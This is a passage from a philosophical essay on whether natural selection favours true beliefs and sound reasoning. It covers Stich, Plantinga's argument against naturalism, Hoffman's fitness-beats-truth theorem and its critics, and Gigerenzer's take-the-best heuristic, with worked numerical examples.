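He suspects that many of the errors reported in the psychological literature arise in a similar way, when people apply a pattern of inference that works within a limited range to problems that nobody faced during most of human prehistory. In one experiment he cites, people judged a sequence of events to be more probable than the least likely event in it. This error could matter in judging the safety of a nuclear reactor, where a disaster may require several separate failures. If three independent failures each have a one in 100 chance, the chance of all three is one in a million. Someone who put it above one in 100 would overestimate it by a factor of more than ten thousand.

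Stich also gives an example of beliefs that outlive their evidence. Psychologists asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them invented feedback, so that some thought they were doing very well, some about average and others very badly. The psychologists then explained the deception and showed each person the instruction sheet that had assigned their feedback. People given flattering feedback still rated their ability well above those given average feedback, and people given discouraging feedback rated theirs below. Stich does not say which useful habit, if any, is being applied too widely here, but one possibility is leaving beliefs alone once they are formed. That would save effort and do little harm in ordinary life, where people rarely receive random feedback on their abilities.

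A defender of the argument can answer that the toad's method is reliable in the wild but not on a laboratory floor covered with shot, so the example does not show that a reliable method can be irrational. One could then say that the method is rational in the wild and irrational in the laboratory. Stich thinks the philosopher Alvin Goldman would accept this, but Stich has doubts and leaves the matter open. One might hesitate because the man who infers rain from every wet street reasons invalidly even where his conclusions are usually true.

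But accepting the answer also weakens the argument from natural selection. If a method is rational only in environments where it is reliable, then selection supports rational reasoning only about problems like those our ancestors faced. It gives little reason to think people are good at the judgements psychologists had criticised, such as those about reactors, medical tests or the odds that Linda is a bank teller.

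Millikan's work suggests a different defence. She explains what a biological mechanism is for by looking at the circumstances in which it helped the ancestors of the animals that now have it. Selection can act only on patterns that recur, so a mechanism's behaviour in a freak situation doesn't show what selection favoured. No toad's ancestors had to deal with shot, so the beanbag toad proves little about how well selection designs toads. This is fair, but it doesn't answer Stich's guess about the rats, which concerned the ordinary diseases of wild rats. Millikan also points out that a mechanism can be an adaptation even if it usually fails. A sperm's tail is an adaptation for reaching an egg, although hardly any sperm get there. By the same reasoning, a way of forming beliefs could be an adaptation even if it seldom produced a true one.

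Defining a rational method as one that selection favours would not answer these objections, though it would make it trivially true that evolved creatures reason rationally. Psychologists say that people break the rules of logic and probability, not that they use methods that did not evolve, so the new definition leaves their finding unchanged. Stich adds that it would also make the intentional stance less useful for prediction. Assuming rationality was attractive because it let us work out what an animal ought to believe without studying its body, surroundings and evolutionary history, and under this definition we would have to study them.

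### The limits of what selection can produce

In *The Fragmentation of Reason*, Stich also argued that even if the most accurate ways of forming beliefs were the fittest, it would not follow that we have them. Selection can only spread variants that already exist in a population, so it could not have favoured a better way of judging probabilities if none of our ancestors was born with one.

Developmental limits are one reason why a useful variant may never appear. Many species of centipede in the genus *Scolopendra* have 21 segments and many others have 23, but biologists have never seen one with 22. The way these animals grow seems to rule it out, however useful the extra segment might be. Genes can also have several effects. Stich's example is albinism in arctic animals, which provides a white coat but also causes serious eye trouble, so selection cannot favour the coat without the bad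 eyes. The example is weak because polar bears are white and have dark, healthy eyes, so selection did eventually produce one without the other, at least in bears. It may also have overcome some of the obstacles to good reasoning, but nobody knows which obstacles there were.

Chance can also eliminate useful mutations. In a large population, a new mutation that raises its bearer's expected number of offspring by one per cent will still die out about 98 times in 100, because its first few carriers may happen not to pass it on. A real improvement in reasoning could have disappeared this way. But over millions of years the same mutation may occur many times, and only one occurrence has to succeed. So chance is a strong reason to doubt that any particular improvement must have spread, but a weaker reason to doubt that human reasoning improved over time.

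It is also possible that some ways of reasoning are not inherited. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen defended human rationality partly by assuming that all normal people share the same competence in reasoning, and briefly suggested that this competence may be innate. Stich calls the suggestion gratuitous. French and Korean speakers have very different mental grammars, and only investigation can show whether people's rules of reasoning differ in the same way. He thinks the experiments make large individual differences very plausible.

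If people pick up ways of reasoning from those around them, as they pick up a language, then selection may have shaped only the capacity to learn. That capacity could serve people well on the whole and still allow a community to pass on bad remedies for epilepsy. It also allows people to acquire better rules than those they started with. For example, when a more ordinary exam result follows an unusually good one, many educated people look for a cause. Statisticians would expect the drop, which they call regression to the mean, because luck probably raised the first result and would not be expected to do so again. Stich observes that people often find statistical inferences like this counter-intuitive at first, but that sensible people come to trust the experts over their own intuitions. Some of the best human reasoning seems to have spread through teaching, and the argument from natural selection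 does not explain why it is good.

### What remains of the argument

Feldman (1988), in *Rationality, Reliability, and Natural Selection*, objected that some of Stich's criticisms depend on unsubstantiated interpretations of psychological experiments. The animal cases also depend heavily on interpretation. Garcia's rats stopped eating something, and saying that they inferred a falsehood about poison is an interpretation of that behavior. Saying that a toad swallowing shot has drawn a conclusion is an even bolder interpretation.

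Yet Feldman also rejects the argument from natural selection, for two reasons. First, even if rational methods would be an advantage, it does not follow that we use them. People would also benefit from being able to live on grass, but they can't. Second, he holds that selection need not favour only reliable methods, or even mainly reliable ones. Neither objection relies on the rats or the toad, so the argument would still fail if Stich had misread every experiment he cites. The second is close to what Stich had been trying to show with the rats.

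*Evolution, Rationality, and the Possibility of Knowledge* goes further. It examines three attempts to link evolution with reliable or rational thinking, including Dennett's, and concludes that evolution gives us no reason to think people routinely meet the standards of reliability or rationality that knowledge requires. This seems too strong. A rat that wrongly blames its food still has to find its nest, recognise its young and notice a cat, and mistakes about these could easily kill it or its offspring. The 80 false verdicts in the invented colony would be a tiny share of the rats' beliefs, if they had any. Selection does give some reason to expect accuracy about matters like these, where errors in any direction are harmful and the animal can easily find out the truth.

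In 1990 Stich concluded only that nothing in evolutionary biology counts against the existence of substantial irrationality. His examples support that conclusion and refute the claim that selection guarantees reliable beliefs or sound reasoning. They do not show that most human beliefs are false, or that selection made people reason badly. But anyone who thinks the people in the card and Linda experiments reasoned well has to show it from what they did and how they understood the task, because their ancestors' survival does not establish it.

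## The case that selection is indifferent to truth

Stich held that selection sometimes rewards false beliefs, but his argument doesn't cast doubt on everyday beliefs such as where the river is. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga thinks that if God did not guide evolution, our survival gives us little reason to trust even those. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues argue, without reference to God, that animals that see the world as it is lose out to animals that see only what matters for survival and reproduction. Both arguments start from the fact that selection acts on beliefs and perceptions only through behaviour.

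### Plantinga's estimate

In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, Plantinga argues against combining evolution with naturalism, the belief that there is no such person as God or anything like God. He does not dispute that human beings evolved, and he thinks God could have directed the process. He writes N for naturalism, E for the claim that we evolved as current theory describes, and R for the claim that our cognitive faculties, such as memory, perception and reason, are reliable. He then asks how probable R is, given N and E.

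To keep human vanity out of the matter, he imagines creatures much like us on a planet much like ours, who evolved without any guidance. Their beliefs could bear on their behaviour in four ways:

- Their beliefs might not cause their behaviour at all. Selection could not then act on the beliefs, and it would be a fluke if most of them were true.
- Their beliefs might cause behaviour, but not because of their content, meaning what they are beliefs about. If a belief is a structure of neurons, its electrical properties move the muscles, and the fact that it is a belief about a tiger may do no further work.
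- The content might affect behaviour but do harm, so that the creatures would be better off without beliefs.
- The content might affect behaviour and help, as common sense supposes.

Plantinga ignores the case in which beliefs do harm, because he thinks it very unlikely, and merges the two cases in which content does nothing. With C for the claim that content affects behaviour, the probability of R is

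P(R given N, E) = P(R given N, E, C) × P(C given N, E) + P(R given N, E, not-C) × P(not-C given N, E).

He puts the chance that the content of beliefs has no effect on behaviour at 0.7, partly because he finds it very hard to see how content could do anything if materialism is true. He puts the chance that our faculties are reliable (R) at 0.2 if content has no effect and at 0.9 if it does. The overall probability of R is then 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.41. He admits that the figures are rough, and adds that if they are impossible to estimate, so is the probability of R.

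Plantinga says that one can change these figures a good deal without much changing the result. Raising 0.9 to 1 does give only 0.44. But if C and not-C are equally likely, the result is 0.55, as he notes, and reliable faculties are more likely than not. With his other figures unchanged, the result exceeds one half once the chance that content affects behaviour exceeds about 43 per cent, and it reaches 0.9 if content is certain to affect behaviour. The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether the content of a belief can affect behaviour if the mind is just the brain.

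### The man who runs from tigers

Plantinga regards 0.9 as a generous figure, even for creatures whose beliefs guide them. Suppose a hungry tiger approaches Paul, a prehistoric hominid. Wanting to live and believing that tigers are dangerous would make him run, but so would many other combinations of desire and belief. Paul might like the idea of being eaten but think this tiger unlikely to eat him, and so run off to look for one that is more likely to. He might want to pet the tiger and believe that the best way to pet it is to run away from it. Or he might think its appearance signals the start of a 1,600-metre race he wants to win.

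Reasons like these would save Paul once but soon get him into trouble in other situations. If he wants to be eaten, he will stay put the first time he meets a tiger that looks likely to eat him. If he thinks running away is the way to pet an animal, he will never tame a dog. As with the forager who feared a spirit in the river, a false belief that serves one purpose often fails at another.

Plantinga recognises that an absurd reason for one act does not show that most of a creature's beliefs could be false. He therefore describes errors that affect everything Paul thinks. Suppose Paul believes that all plants and animals are witches, and can refer to them only as witches. Then his belief that the striped witch is dangerous is false, as are nearly all his other beliefs about living things. He still runs from tigers and picks berries as well as anyone.

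This example is much harder to dismiss, but it still requires Paul to be right about where the striped thing is, how fast it moves and what it eats. His beliefs are false as wholes because each contains the same mistake, which doesn't affect what he does. A defender of the argument from natural selection could accept that selection might leave such a mistake alone, and still hold that it made Paul accurate about everything that does affect his behavior.

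### From low probability to self-defeat

Plantinga next argues that anyone who accepts naturalism and evolution, and sees that the probability of R is low or impossible to estimate, has a defeater for R, meaning a reason to stop believing it. Someone who came to believe that alien scientists were feeding him mostly false beliefs would have a defeater for trusting his own mind. Plantinga thinks that not knowing the probability is enough to create a defeater. If you bought a thermometer and then learned that the factory's owner hates modern technology and deliberately makes some of his instruments unreliable, you would not trust it, even though you could not say how likely it was to work.

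Once you doubt all your faculties, no argument can restore your confidence, because you would need those faculties to judge the argument. A laboratory test would not help either, since you would have to trust your eyes to read the report. Your belief in naturalism and evolution came from the same faculties, so you have a defeater for that belief too. Plantinga concludes that nobody who has followed the argument can rationally accept naturalism and evolution together, even though both might be true.

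Most of the eleven critics in *Naturalism Defeated*, a collection that James Beilby edited in 2002, concentrate on these later steps. Trenton Merricks argues that a low probability of this sort does not, in general, justify doubt. Given only that Anna bought one of a million lottery tickets, she probably didn't win, but if she saw her number come up, she need not doubt that she did. Plantinga can reply that Anna is relying on her eyesight, whereas his argument questions whether such faculties are reliable. Ernest Sosa objects that anyone who tries to vouch for their own faculties faces circularity, not only naturalists. Plantinga answers that the naturalist already has a reason for doubt, which no account of reliable faculties can remove. That reason is the probability, so his argument depends on how well he can show that the probability is low or unknowable.

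### Whether truth can make no difference

Boudry and Vlerick (2014) dispute that case in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*. Plantinga had observed that many organisms survive without any beliefs, and therefore without true ones. Boudry and Vlerick reply that most organisms also survive without wings, but wings are still important to birds, whose ancestors came to depend on flight. Similarly, once a lineage depends on beliefs to guide its behavior, it needs beliefs that are at least roughly true about the things that matter to it.

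Boudry and Vlerick also reject Plantinga's reason for thinking that content has no effect on behaviour. Plantinga claims that a belief with the same neurons but different content would have moved the same muscles. They answer that this treats content as a label that could be swapped without changing the neurons. If someone swaps the labels on the 3 and 4 keys of a calculator, the machine still adds correctly, and the key now labelled "4" still stands for 3 because of how it is connected to the rest of the machine. They borrow another example from the philosopher Stephen Law. Suppose some inner state, combined with a strong desire for water, typically sends creatures five miles south. That state is quite likely to be the belief that there is water five miles south, and rather unlikely to be the belief that it is five miles north. If content and behaviour are linked in this way, selection on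 behaviour is also selection on content.

Some materialists say that having a certain content just is having certain neural properties. Plantinga replies that those properties cause the same behaviour whether the content is true or false. He concludes that if all we know about a belief is that it is adaptive, we should put the chance that it is true at about one half. For a creature with 1,000 independent beliefs, the chance that at least three quarters of them are true would then be less than 1 in 10^58.

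The reply seems to confuse what a belief makes an animal do with whether doing it helps. In Boudry and Vlerick's example, a hominid believes that a mushroom is not poisonous. He will eat it whether or not he is right, as Plantinga says, but he gets a meal if he is right and may die if he is wrong. The truth of the belief therefore affects his fitness. The calculation is also weak because beliefs are not independent of one another, as coin tosses are. If he can smell the difference between edible and poisonous mushrooms, he will be right about thousands of mushrooms for the same reason.

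Boudry and Vlerick refer readers to the philosopher Evan Fales on Paul's stranger motives. Fales defends the common-sense view that true beliefs guide action better than false ones, apart from contrived exceptions. He also argues that the machinery for forming beliefs uses too much energy to have evolved without affecting behaviour. This makes it seem unlikely that beliefs have no effect on behaviour, though it does not by itself show that most beliefs are true.

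Finally, Boudry and Vlerick argue that unreliable minds could still justify a theory like evolution, because people can check one fallible method against another. Suppose three independent methods each give the right answer to a yes-or-no question seven times in ten. The answer on which at least two agree will be right about 78 per cent of the time. Science adds instruments, mathematics and other people's criticism, and it has led biologists to reject the strong intuition that each species has a fixed essence. But checking works only if the methods are better than chance. If each of the three is right half the time, the majority will also be right half the time. So this is a good answer to someone who thinks our untrained judgement is often wrong, but not to someone who thinks it is no better than chance.

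### Fodor's neutrality

Fodor claimed in 1981 that selection secures the elements of logic, but he later changed his mind. In *Is Science Biologically Possible?*, he holds that evolution gives us no reason to expect our faculties to be either reliable or unreliable. He rejects Plantinga's claim that evolution without God makes reliability improbable, and describes a plausible history in which selection favoured our minds because they produced mostly true beliefs that helped their owners. If this could easily have happened, Plantinga's claim is wrong, even if the history is not correct. Showing that it could have happened does not, however, make reliability probable.

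Plantinga replies that nobody has explained how a belief's content could help cause behaviour, so Fodor's history assumes what the naturalist still has to show. A reviewer of *Naturalism Defeated* in a philosophy journal complains that neither Plantinga nor his critics in the volume consider Millikan's work, which offers such an explanation.

Fodor seems to be right about the theory of natural selection taken on its own. The theory does not imply, for example, that moles have weak eyes. But once we add that moles live in dark tunnels, it gives us some reason to expect weak eyes. Similarly, if we know that an animal must catch moving prey, selection gives us some reason to expect it to judge distances well. Fodor's claim of neutrality is therefore more convincing about minds in general than about particular abilities in animals whose way of life we know.

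### Perception that tracks only payoffs

Hoffman accepts that perception guides behaviour, and asks which kind of perception most increases fitness. Mark et al. (2010), who include Hoffman, compare perception to a computer desktop. The icon for a file may be blue and sit in a corner of the screen, but the file itself has no colour and is not in the corner. The icon is useful because it hides the complicated truth about the machine. On Hoffman's interface theory of perception, what we see need not resemble the world any more than icons resemble files.

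Hoffman's argument depends largely on the fact that more of a resource is not always better. Animals die from too little water or salt and also from too much. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022), which criticizes Hoffman, explains his idea with a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty pools. The table uses the paper's payoffs for eleven amounts of a resource, here the salt in eleven pools. Each frog has only two sensations, labelled red and green. The accurate frog sees the less salty pools as red and the saltier ones as green, while the payoff-tuned frog sees bad pools as red and good ones as green.

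| Saltiness | Payoff | Accurate frog sees | Payoff-tuned frog sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | red | red |
| 2 | 2 | red | red |
| 3 | 10 | red | red |
| 4 | 15 | red | green |
| 5 | 19 | red | green |
| 6 | 20 | green | green |
| 7 | 19 | green | green |
| 8 | 15 | green | green |
| 9 | 10 | green | red |
| 10 | 2 | green | red |
| 11 | 0 | green | red |

Suppose all eleven pools are available, and each frog picks at random among the pools of the colour with the higher average payoff. For the accurate frog, red pools average 9.2 and green pools 11, so it chooses green. The payoff-tuned frog also chooses green, but the pools it sees as green average 17.6. It cannot tell the freshest pool from the saltiest, since both look red to it, but this does it no harm because both are useless for its eggs. In computer simulations where animals compete at a single such task, the payoff-tuned animals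 usually take over the population and the accurate ones nearly die out.

### The fitness-beats-truth theorem

Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) generalize this in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*. In their game, two animals choose between territories that they know only through their sensations. An animal using the Truth strategy works out which state of the world most probably caused each sensation, then picks the sensation whose most probable state has the highest payoff. An animal using the Fitness-only strategy averages the payoffs of all the states that could have caused each sensation, weighted by their probability, and picks the sensation with the highest average.

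Their worked example has three foods, with payoffs of 20, 4 and 3, and two sensations, say smells. Of every 28 meals, 4 are the rich food, 12 the middling one and 12 the poor one. The first smell comes from 1 rich, 9 middling and 3 poor meals, and the second from 3 rich, 3 middling and 9 poor ones. A Truth animal takes the first smell for middling food and the second for poor food, so it chooses the first and averages (20 + 36 + 9) / 13 = 5. A Fitness-only animal chooses the second and averages (60 + 12 + 27) / 15 = 6.6.

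Fitness-only can never have the lower expected payoff in a free choice, because it picks the highest by definition. The theorem concerns how often it is strictly better. One strategy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well against both kinds of opponent and better against at least one, in which case it eventually takes over a very large population. If animals have n possible sensations, then over all possible payoff functions and prior probabilities, the chance that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least

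(n − 3) / (n − 1).

The probability that a perceptual strategy tuned only to fitness strictly dominates the Truth strategy is at least one half for 5 possible sensations, 0.8 for 11 and 0.98 for 101. Prakash and colleagues conclude that selection will generally drive the Truth strategy to extinction.

The proof estimates how often the two strategies prefer the same territory, since Fitness-only might not dominate when they do. It counts n ways of agreeing among n(n − 1)/2 pairs of territories, which gives a probability of 2/(n − 1). This cannot be exactly right, because it gives a probability of 2 for two sensations. More seriously, the calculation treats the two preferences as unrelated, although both depend on the same payoffs and probabilities. If each sensation covers a narrow range of saltiness, and pools of similar saltiness have similar payoffs, the two strategies will nearly always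 agree. Prakash and colleagues allow payoffs to vary arbitrarily from one state to the next, but Berke and colleagues point out that perceiving saltiness would then be useless.

Fitness-only uses the correct probability of every food behind each smell, while Truth discards everything except the likeliest food, so Fitness-only does not win by being ignorant of the world. A homeowner who buys fire insurance reasons in the same way as Fitness-only. A fire is unlikely, but it would be foolish to act as if it were impossible. The theorem is strong evidence against acting on one's single best guess, but much weaker evidence about whether selection favours inaccurate perception.

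Prakash and colleagues say they put both strategies in one framework so that the two could compete, and that they do not themselves believe perception is inference about an objective world. The abstract of the published version of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* therefore states the result as a conditional: if perception does involve such inference, Fitness-only does consistently better. But Fitness-only also infers the probabilities of states of the world, so its success does not obviously support a theory on which perception involves no such inference.

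Hoffman rejects the idea that the payoff-tuned frog perceives a truth, namely which pools are good for its eggs. In a reply to the philosopher Jonathan Cohen, published in Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019), he writes that perceptual experiences are good-enough solutions to the problem of outcompeting rivals, and do not truthfully represent either payoffs or objective features of the world. That may be so in nature, but in his group's model the Fitness-only animal ranks its options by expected payoff without error.

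### Animals with more than one goal

The frog in the table only lays eggs. Real frogs also eat and hide, and a pool that is bad for one purpose may be excellent for another. Suppose the frog feeds on larvae that prefer fresh water, with invented payoffs, from the freshest pool to the saltiest, of 20, 19, 15, 10, 6, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Suppose it also hides from predators that avoid salt, with the same payoffs in reverse order. Neither frog can change how pools look to it, but each knows what it is currently trying to do and picks the better colour for that purpose.

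| Task | Accurate frog | Payoff-tuned frog |
|---|---|---|
| Laying eggs | 11.0 | 17.6 |
| Feeding | 14.0 | 9.0 |
| Hiding | 12.2 | 9.0 |
| Average | 12.4 | 11.9 |

If the frogs only laid eggs and fed, the payoff-tuned frog would still be ahead, 13.3 to 12.5. The accurate frog moves ahead when they also have to hide. The payoff-tuned frog does badly at its new tasks because it cannot tell very fresh pools from very salty ones, a difference that did not matter when it was only choosing where to lay.

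Martínez finds the same reversal in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, using a model closer to Hoffman's. An animal detects some quantity, such as the strength of a smell, and one part of its brain sends one of four signals to another part that chooses between resources. Martínez calls a set of signals truthful if it preserves order, so that a higher signal always means a stronger smell. For one payoff curve that peaks in the middle, the best order-preserving signals score 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while signals that follow the payoffs score 0.67.

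He then considers bark beetles, some of which judge a tree by both its smell and the colour of its bark. In his version, a weak smell is best when the bark is dark and a strong smell is best when it is light. The part of the brain that reports the smell has no information about the bark's colour, so it cannot signal which smell is useful. It does best by reporting how strong the smell is, so that the choice can be made where the colour information is available. The order-preserving signals now earn 0.66, against 0.44 for signals that follow both payoff curves at once. The payoff-following signals do better again only when the two curves mostly overlap.

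Martínez compares the best possible strategies, whereas Berke and colleagues let strategies evolve. They simulated populations of 1,000 animals, each of which saw eleven amounts of a resource as either red or green. An animal's colours stayed the same whatever its task. They counted a way of seeing as accurate if it preserved order, so that every amount that looked red was smaller than every amount that looked green, or the reverse. The simulations began with random colourings, about 99 per cent of which were inaccurate, and ran for 1,500 generations. Each animal made 100 choices, and the more successful ones left more offspring, which inherited their colours with occasional changes. Berke and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each number of tasks.

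With a single task, accurate perception became the most common kind in only 8 per cent of the simulations, which largely reproduces the results of Hoffman's group. The figure rose to 12 per cent with five tasks, more than half with 200, and 97 per cent with 2,000. Real animals might not need hundreds of tasks, because Berke and colleagues drew theirs at random and many were alike. In simulations with only two tasks, accurate perception won 91 per cent of the time when the payoff curves overlapped by about half, and every time when they overlapped by about a tenth.

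These results do not contradict the theorem. The animals in the simulations choose the colour with the higher average payoff, as the Fitness-only strategy requires. The theorem compares two ways of using sensations that an animal already has, while the simulations test which sensations will evolve. An animal can therefore choose entirely by payoff and still do best with senses that represent the world accurately.

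### How much accuracy varied goals require

The argument from varied goals depends on perception staying the same when goals change. If a pool looked different to a frog when it was hungry and when it was about to lay eggs, the frog could do well with a different misleading picture for each purpose. Berke and colleagues think human perception does not work like this. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them. They acknowledge that psychologists disagree about how far goals and beliefs alter what we see, and that an animal with few goals, perhaps a dung beetle, may have an interface of the kind Hoffman describes.

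Berke and colleagues' standard of accuracy is fairly undemanding, since an animal meets it by telling larger amounts from smaller ones in two broad classes. Edelman (2014), in *Varieties of perceptual truth and their possible evolutionary roots*, defends a similar view. He accepts that perception is an interface, but argues that it can be truthful about relations and that selection should favour this kind of truth. Hoffman's larger claim is that the three-dimensional objects we see belong to our interface and not to the world. The simulations cannot refute this claim, because the programmers built ordered amounts into the simulated world. Berke and colleagues go too far when they conclude that varied goals lead us "to perceive the world as it is". Their evidence supports the more limited claim that creatures with many goals will accurately perceive the features those goals depend on.

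Having varied goals would not correct Paul's belief in witches. He uses distances for hunting, throwing and climbing as well as for running away, so misjudging how far away a tiger is would hurt him in all of these activities. But his belief that the tiger is a witch makes no difference to any of them, so selection has little effect on it, as on false beliefs about how the world began.

The simulations also do not test whether selection favours good reasoning. The simulated animals always know which task they face and always work out correctly which colour brings the greater reward on average, because Berke and colleagues built these abilities into the program rather than letting them evolve. Accurate perception does not guarantee good reasoning, since a person with perfect eyesight can read the description of Linda and still judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than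 a bank teller.

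## The case that cheap methods of reasoning are the rational ones

In the simulations of Berke and colleagues, working out which colour to choose took the animals no time or energy. Real animals need both to think. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of its energy at rest. An animal that stops to think may lose its food or be eaten, and gathering more information usually means more walking, waiting or risk. Some psychologists conclude that selection favoured quick and frugal ways of reasoning. They also consider such reasoning rational when the standard allows for the time and energy thinking takes and for the surroundings in which people reason.

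### What a right answer is worth

Suppose a forager has two ways of telling whether a hollow tree holds honey. Method A gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time and costs 10 units of effort. Method B is right 85 per cent of the time and costs 2. If a right answer is worth V units and a wrong one nothing, the forager's average gain is

0.95V − 10 with method A, and 0.85V − 2 with method B.

If a right answer is worth V units, A yields 0.10V − 8 more than B on average, so A is better only when V is more than 80. When a right answer is worth 50, A yields 37.5 on average and B yields 40.5. When it is worth 200, A yields 180 and B yields 168. Method B makes three times as many errors, but selection would still favour it when little is at stake, and it is hard to call the forager foolish for using it then.

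She would do best to use B on small trees and A on large ones. Suppose one tree in five is large, and a right answer is worth 200 units for a large tree and 50 for a small one. She gains 66 units a tree on average if she uses either method on every tree, and 68.4 if she switches. But choosing a method for each tree also takes thought, because she must first tell the large trees from the small ones. If that uses more than 2.4 units a tree, she does better to stick to one method.

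Whether a method suits its surroundings matters as much as how little effort it takes. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) describes how some ants measure a crack in a rock that might serve as a nest. An ant runs around inside on an irregular path for a fixed time, leaving a scent trail. It then leaves, returns to run around on a different path, and judges the size of the cavity by how often it crosses the old trail. Ants crossed the trail 1.96 times as often in nests half as large as others, so the method is remarkably accurate, but it would fail if the scent faded between visits. Gigerenzer calls a method ecologically rational when it suits the environment in which someone uses it, whether or not it follows the rules of logic or probability.

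### Take the best

Gigerenzer took up an idea of Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, who argued in the 1950s that people look for options that are good enough and do not search for the best. Someone hunting for a house, for example, may take the first that meets her requirements. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, turned this idea into exact rules for making inferences from memory. They called their main rule "take the best". A person who uses it to judge which of two German cities has more inhabitants proceeds like this:

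1. If you recognise only one of the cities, choose it. If you recognise neither, guess.
2. If you recognise both, recall the most trustworthy cue, meaning a fact that tends to go with a large population, such as being the national capital.
3. If you know that one city has this feature, and do not know that the other has it too, choose the city that has it and stop.
4. Otherwise, try the next most trustworthy cue. If you run out of cues, guess.

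Suppose someone is judging whether Munich or Heidelberg is larger. She knows that neither is the capital, but not whether either has hosted a major exposition, which is the next cue. She does know that Munich has a football team in the top league and Heidelberg does not, so she chooses Munich. She stops there, so nothing she might remember about universities or trains could change her choice. When only one city in a pair has a team, that city is the larger one 87 per cent of the time, but only 30 per cent of all pairs are like that, so she will often need another cue.

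Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested the rule on the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, using nine cues. They simulated people who recognised from none to all of the cities and knew from none to all of the facts about the ones they recognised. For each combination, they simulated 500 people, each of whom judged all 3,403 pairs of cities. In a survey of 26 Chicago students, the cities a student recognised were larger than the ones the student didn't recognise in about 80 per cent of comparisons, and Gigerenzer and Goldstein made recognition equally reliable for the simulated people.

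The main competitor was multiple regression, a standard statistical method that finds the weight for each cue that best fits the data. Gigerenzer and Goldstein calculated these weights from the actual populations, which take the best never used. Averaged over the different states of knowledge, take the best was right 65.8 per cent of the time, regression 65.7 per cent, and counting each city's good features 65.6 per cent. Take the best was therefore about as accurate as regression, and where people knew all the facts about the cities they recognised, regression was ahead by 0.3 percentage points. But people using take the best looked up an average of only 5.9 pieces of information per pair, out of a possible 20.

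Two other methods, which also counted features against a city, scored only about 62 per cent. They did worse because they sometimes favoured a city the person had never heard of, and the gap disappeared when Gigerenzer and Goldstein added the recognition rule. Knowing which cues are most reliable mattered less, since simulated people who tried the cues in random order still got 64.7 per cent right.

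This contest shows how accurate the rule is, not whether people follow it. Gigerenzer and Goldstein have some evidence on that too, from experiments in which the recognition step correctly predicted 90 to 100 per cent of each person's choices, even after the experimenters had taught people facts that pointed the other way. Selection cannot have adapted anyone to guessing the populations of German cities, so if people do use the rule for this, they must be applying a general habit or something they have learned.

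### Why ignoring information can improve prediction

A harder test is to find the weights or the order of the cues from one half of the data and then predict the other half. Gigerenzer and Brighton report 20 such comparisons. In one, the task was to judge which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Across all 20, regression best matched the half used for fitting, but both take the best and simple counting made better predictions on average. Take the best used an average of 2.4 cues per decision, while the other two methods used 7.7. Half of the data sets came from a regression textbook, so the selection was not biased against regression.

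The explanation is that a flexible method learns accidents along with regularities. Gigerenzer and Brighton show this with the daily temperatures in London in 2000. They fitted curves to random samples of 30 days, and the more bends they allowed a curve, the more closely it matched those days. But a fairly simple curve predicted the other days best, because the more flexible ones followed chance warm and cold spells. In general,

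total error = bias² + variance + noise.

A biased method can be more accurate than an unbiased one when data are scarce. Bias is the distance between the truth and a method's average answer over many samples. Variance measures how much the answers differ from one sample to the next, and noise is the part of the error that no method can remove. Suppose a hunter's crude way of estimating the size of a herd is three animals too low on average, with a variance of 1, while a more elaborate way is right on average but has a variance of 16. Leaving noise aside, the average squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, which is 9 + 1 = 10 for the crude method and 16 for the elaborate one. With ten times as many observations, both variances fall to a tenth, so the crude method's error is 9.1 and the elaborate method's is 1.6.

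The take-the-best rule benefits from ignoring how cues overlap. A city with a famous football club is also likely to have good train connections, so knowing about the trains adds little once one knows about the club. Regression estimates these overlaps, but does so badly when it has data on only a few cities. When researchers changed the take-the-best rule to account for overlaps, it did no better than the more complicated methods.

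The psychologists Nick Chater, Mike Oaksford and colleagues disputed these results in 2003. They compared take the best with a neural network and other sophisticated methods on the same cities. It did as well as the others or better when the methods learned from up to 40 per cent of the cities, but fell behind when they learned from more. Brighton then pointed out that they had tested each method partly on cities it had already learned from, which favours methods that memorise chance patterns. When he tested the methods only on new cities, take the best did better than the others however many cities they had learned from. But Gigerenzer and Brighton also constructed two artificial environments, and take the best beat the version that takes account of overlaps in one and lost to it in the other.

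A later result seems more damaging to the idea that less information is better. In 2018 the psychologists Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love placed take the best and regression at opposite ends of a single range of statistical methods. In their simulations, the best predictions always came from methods in between, which gave weak evidence less weight without ignoring it. So ignoring information can give better predictions than using it badly, but worse ones than using it well. If that is right in general, the main reason to use take the best is that better methods require more work.

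### Doing the best one can with limited computation

According to the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths' theory of resource rationality, people reason optimally given the limits on their time and computing power. To explain a habit of thought, one works out what problem it solves, which methods the brain could use and how much time and computing each would take, and then finds the method that best balances accuracy against time and computing. The choice between methods A and B is a small example. Lieder and Griffiths also explain anchoring this way. People who estimate a number tend to start from an initial guess and adjust it too little. If each adjustment takes time and improves the estimate by less than the one before, it can be best to stop before reaching the right answer.

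Gigerenzer also recommends simple methods, but he had already rejected this kind of reason for them. In *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) object to theories on which people stop looking for information once further search is no longer worth the effort. Applying that rule exactly requires knowing the value of information one does not yet have, and the calculation may require more knowledge than finding the best answer would. The forager who must spend effort to learn which trees deserve effort has a mild form of this problem.

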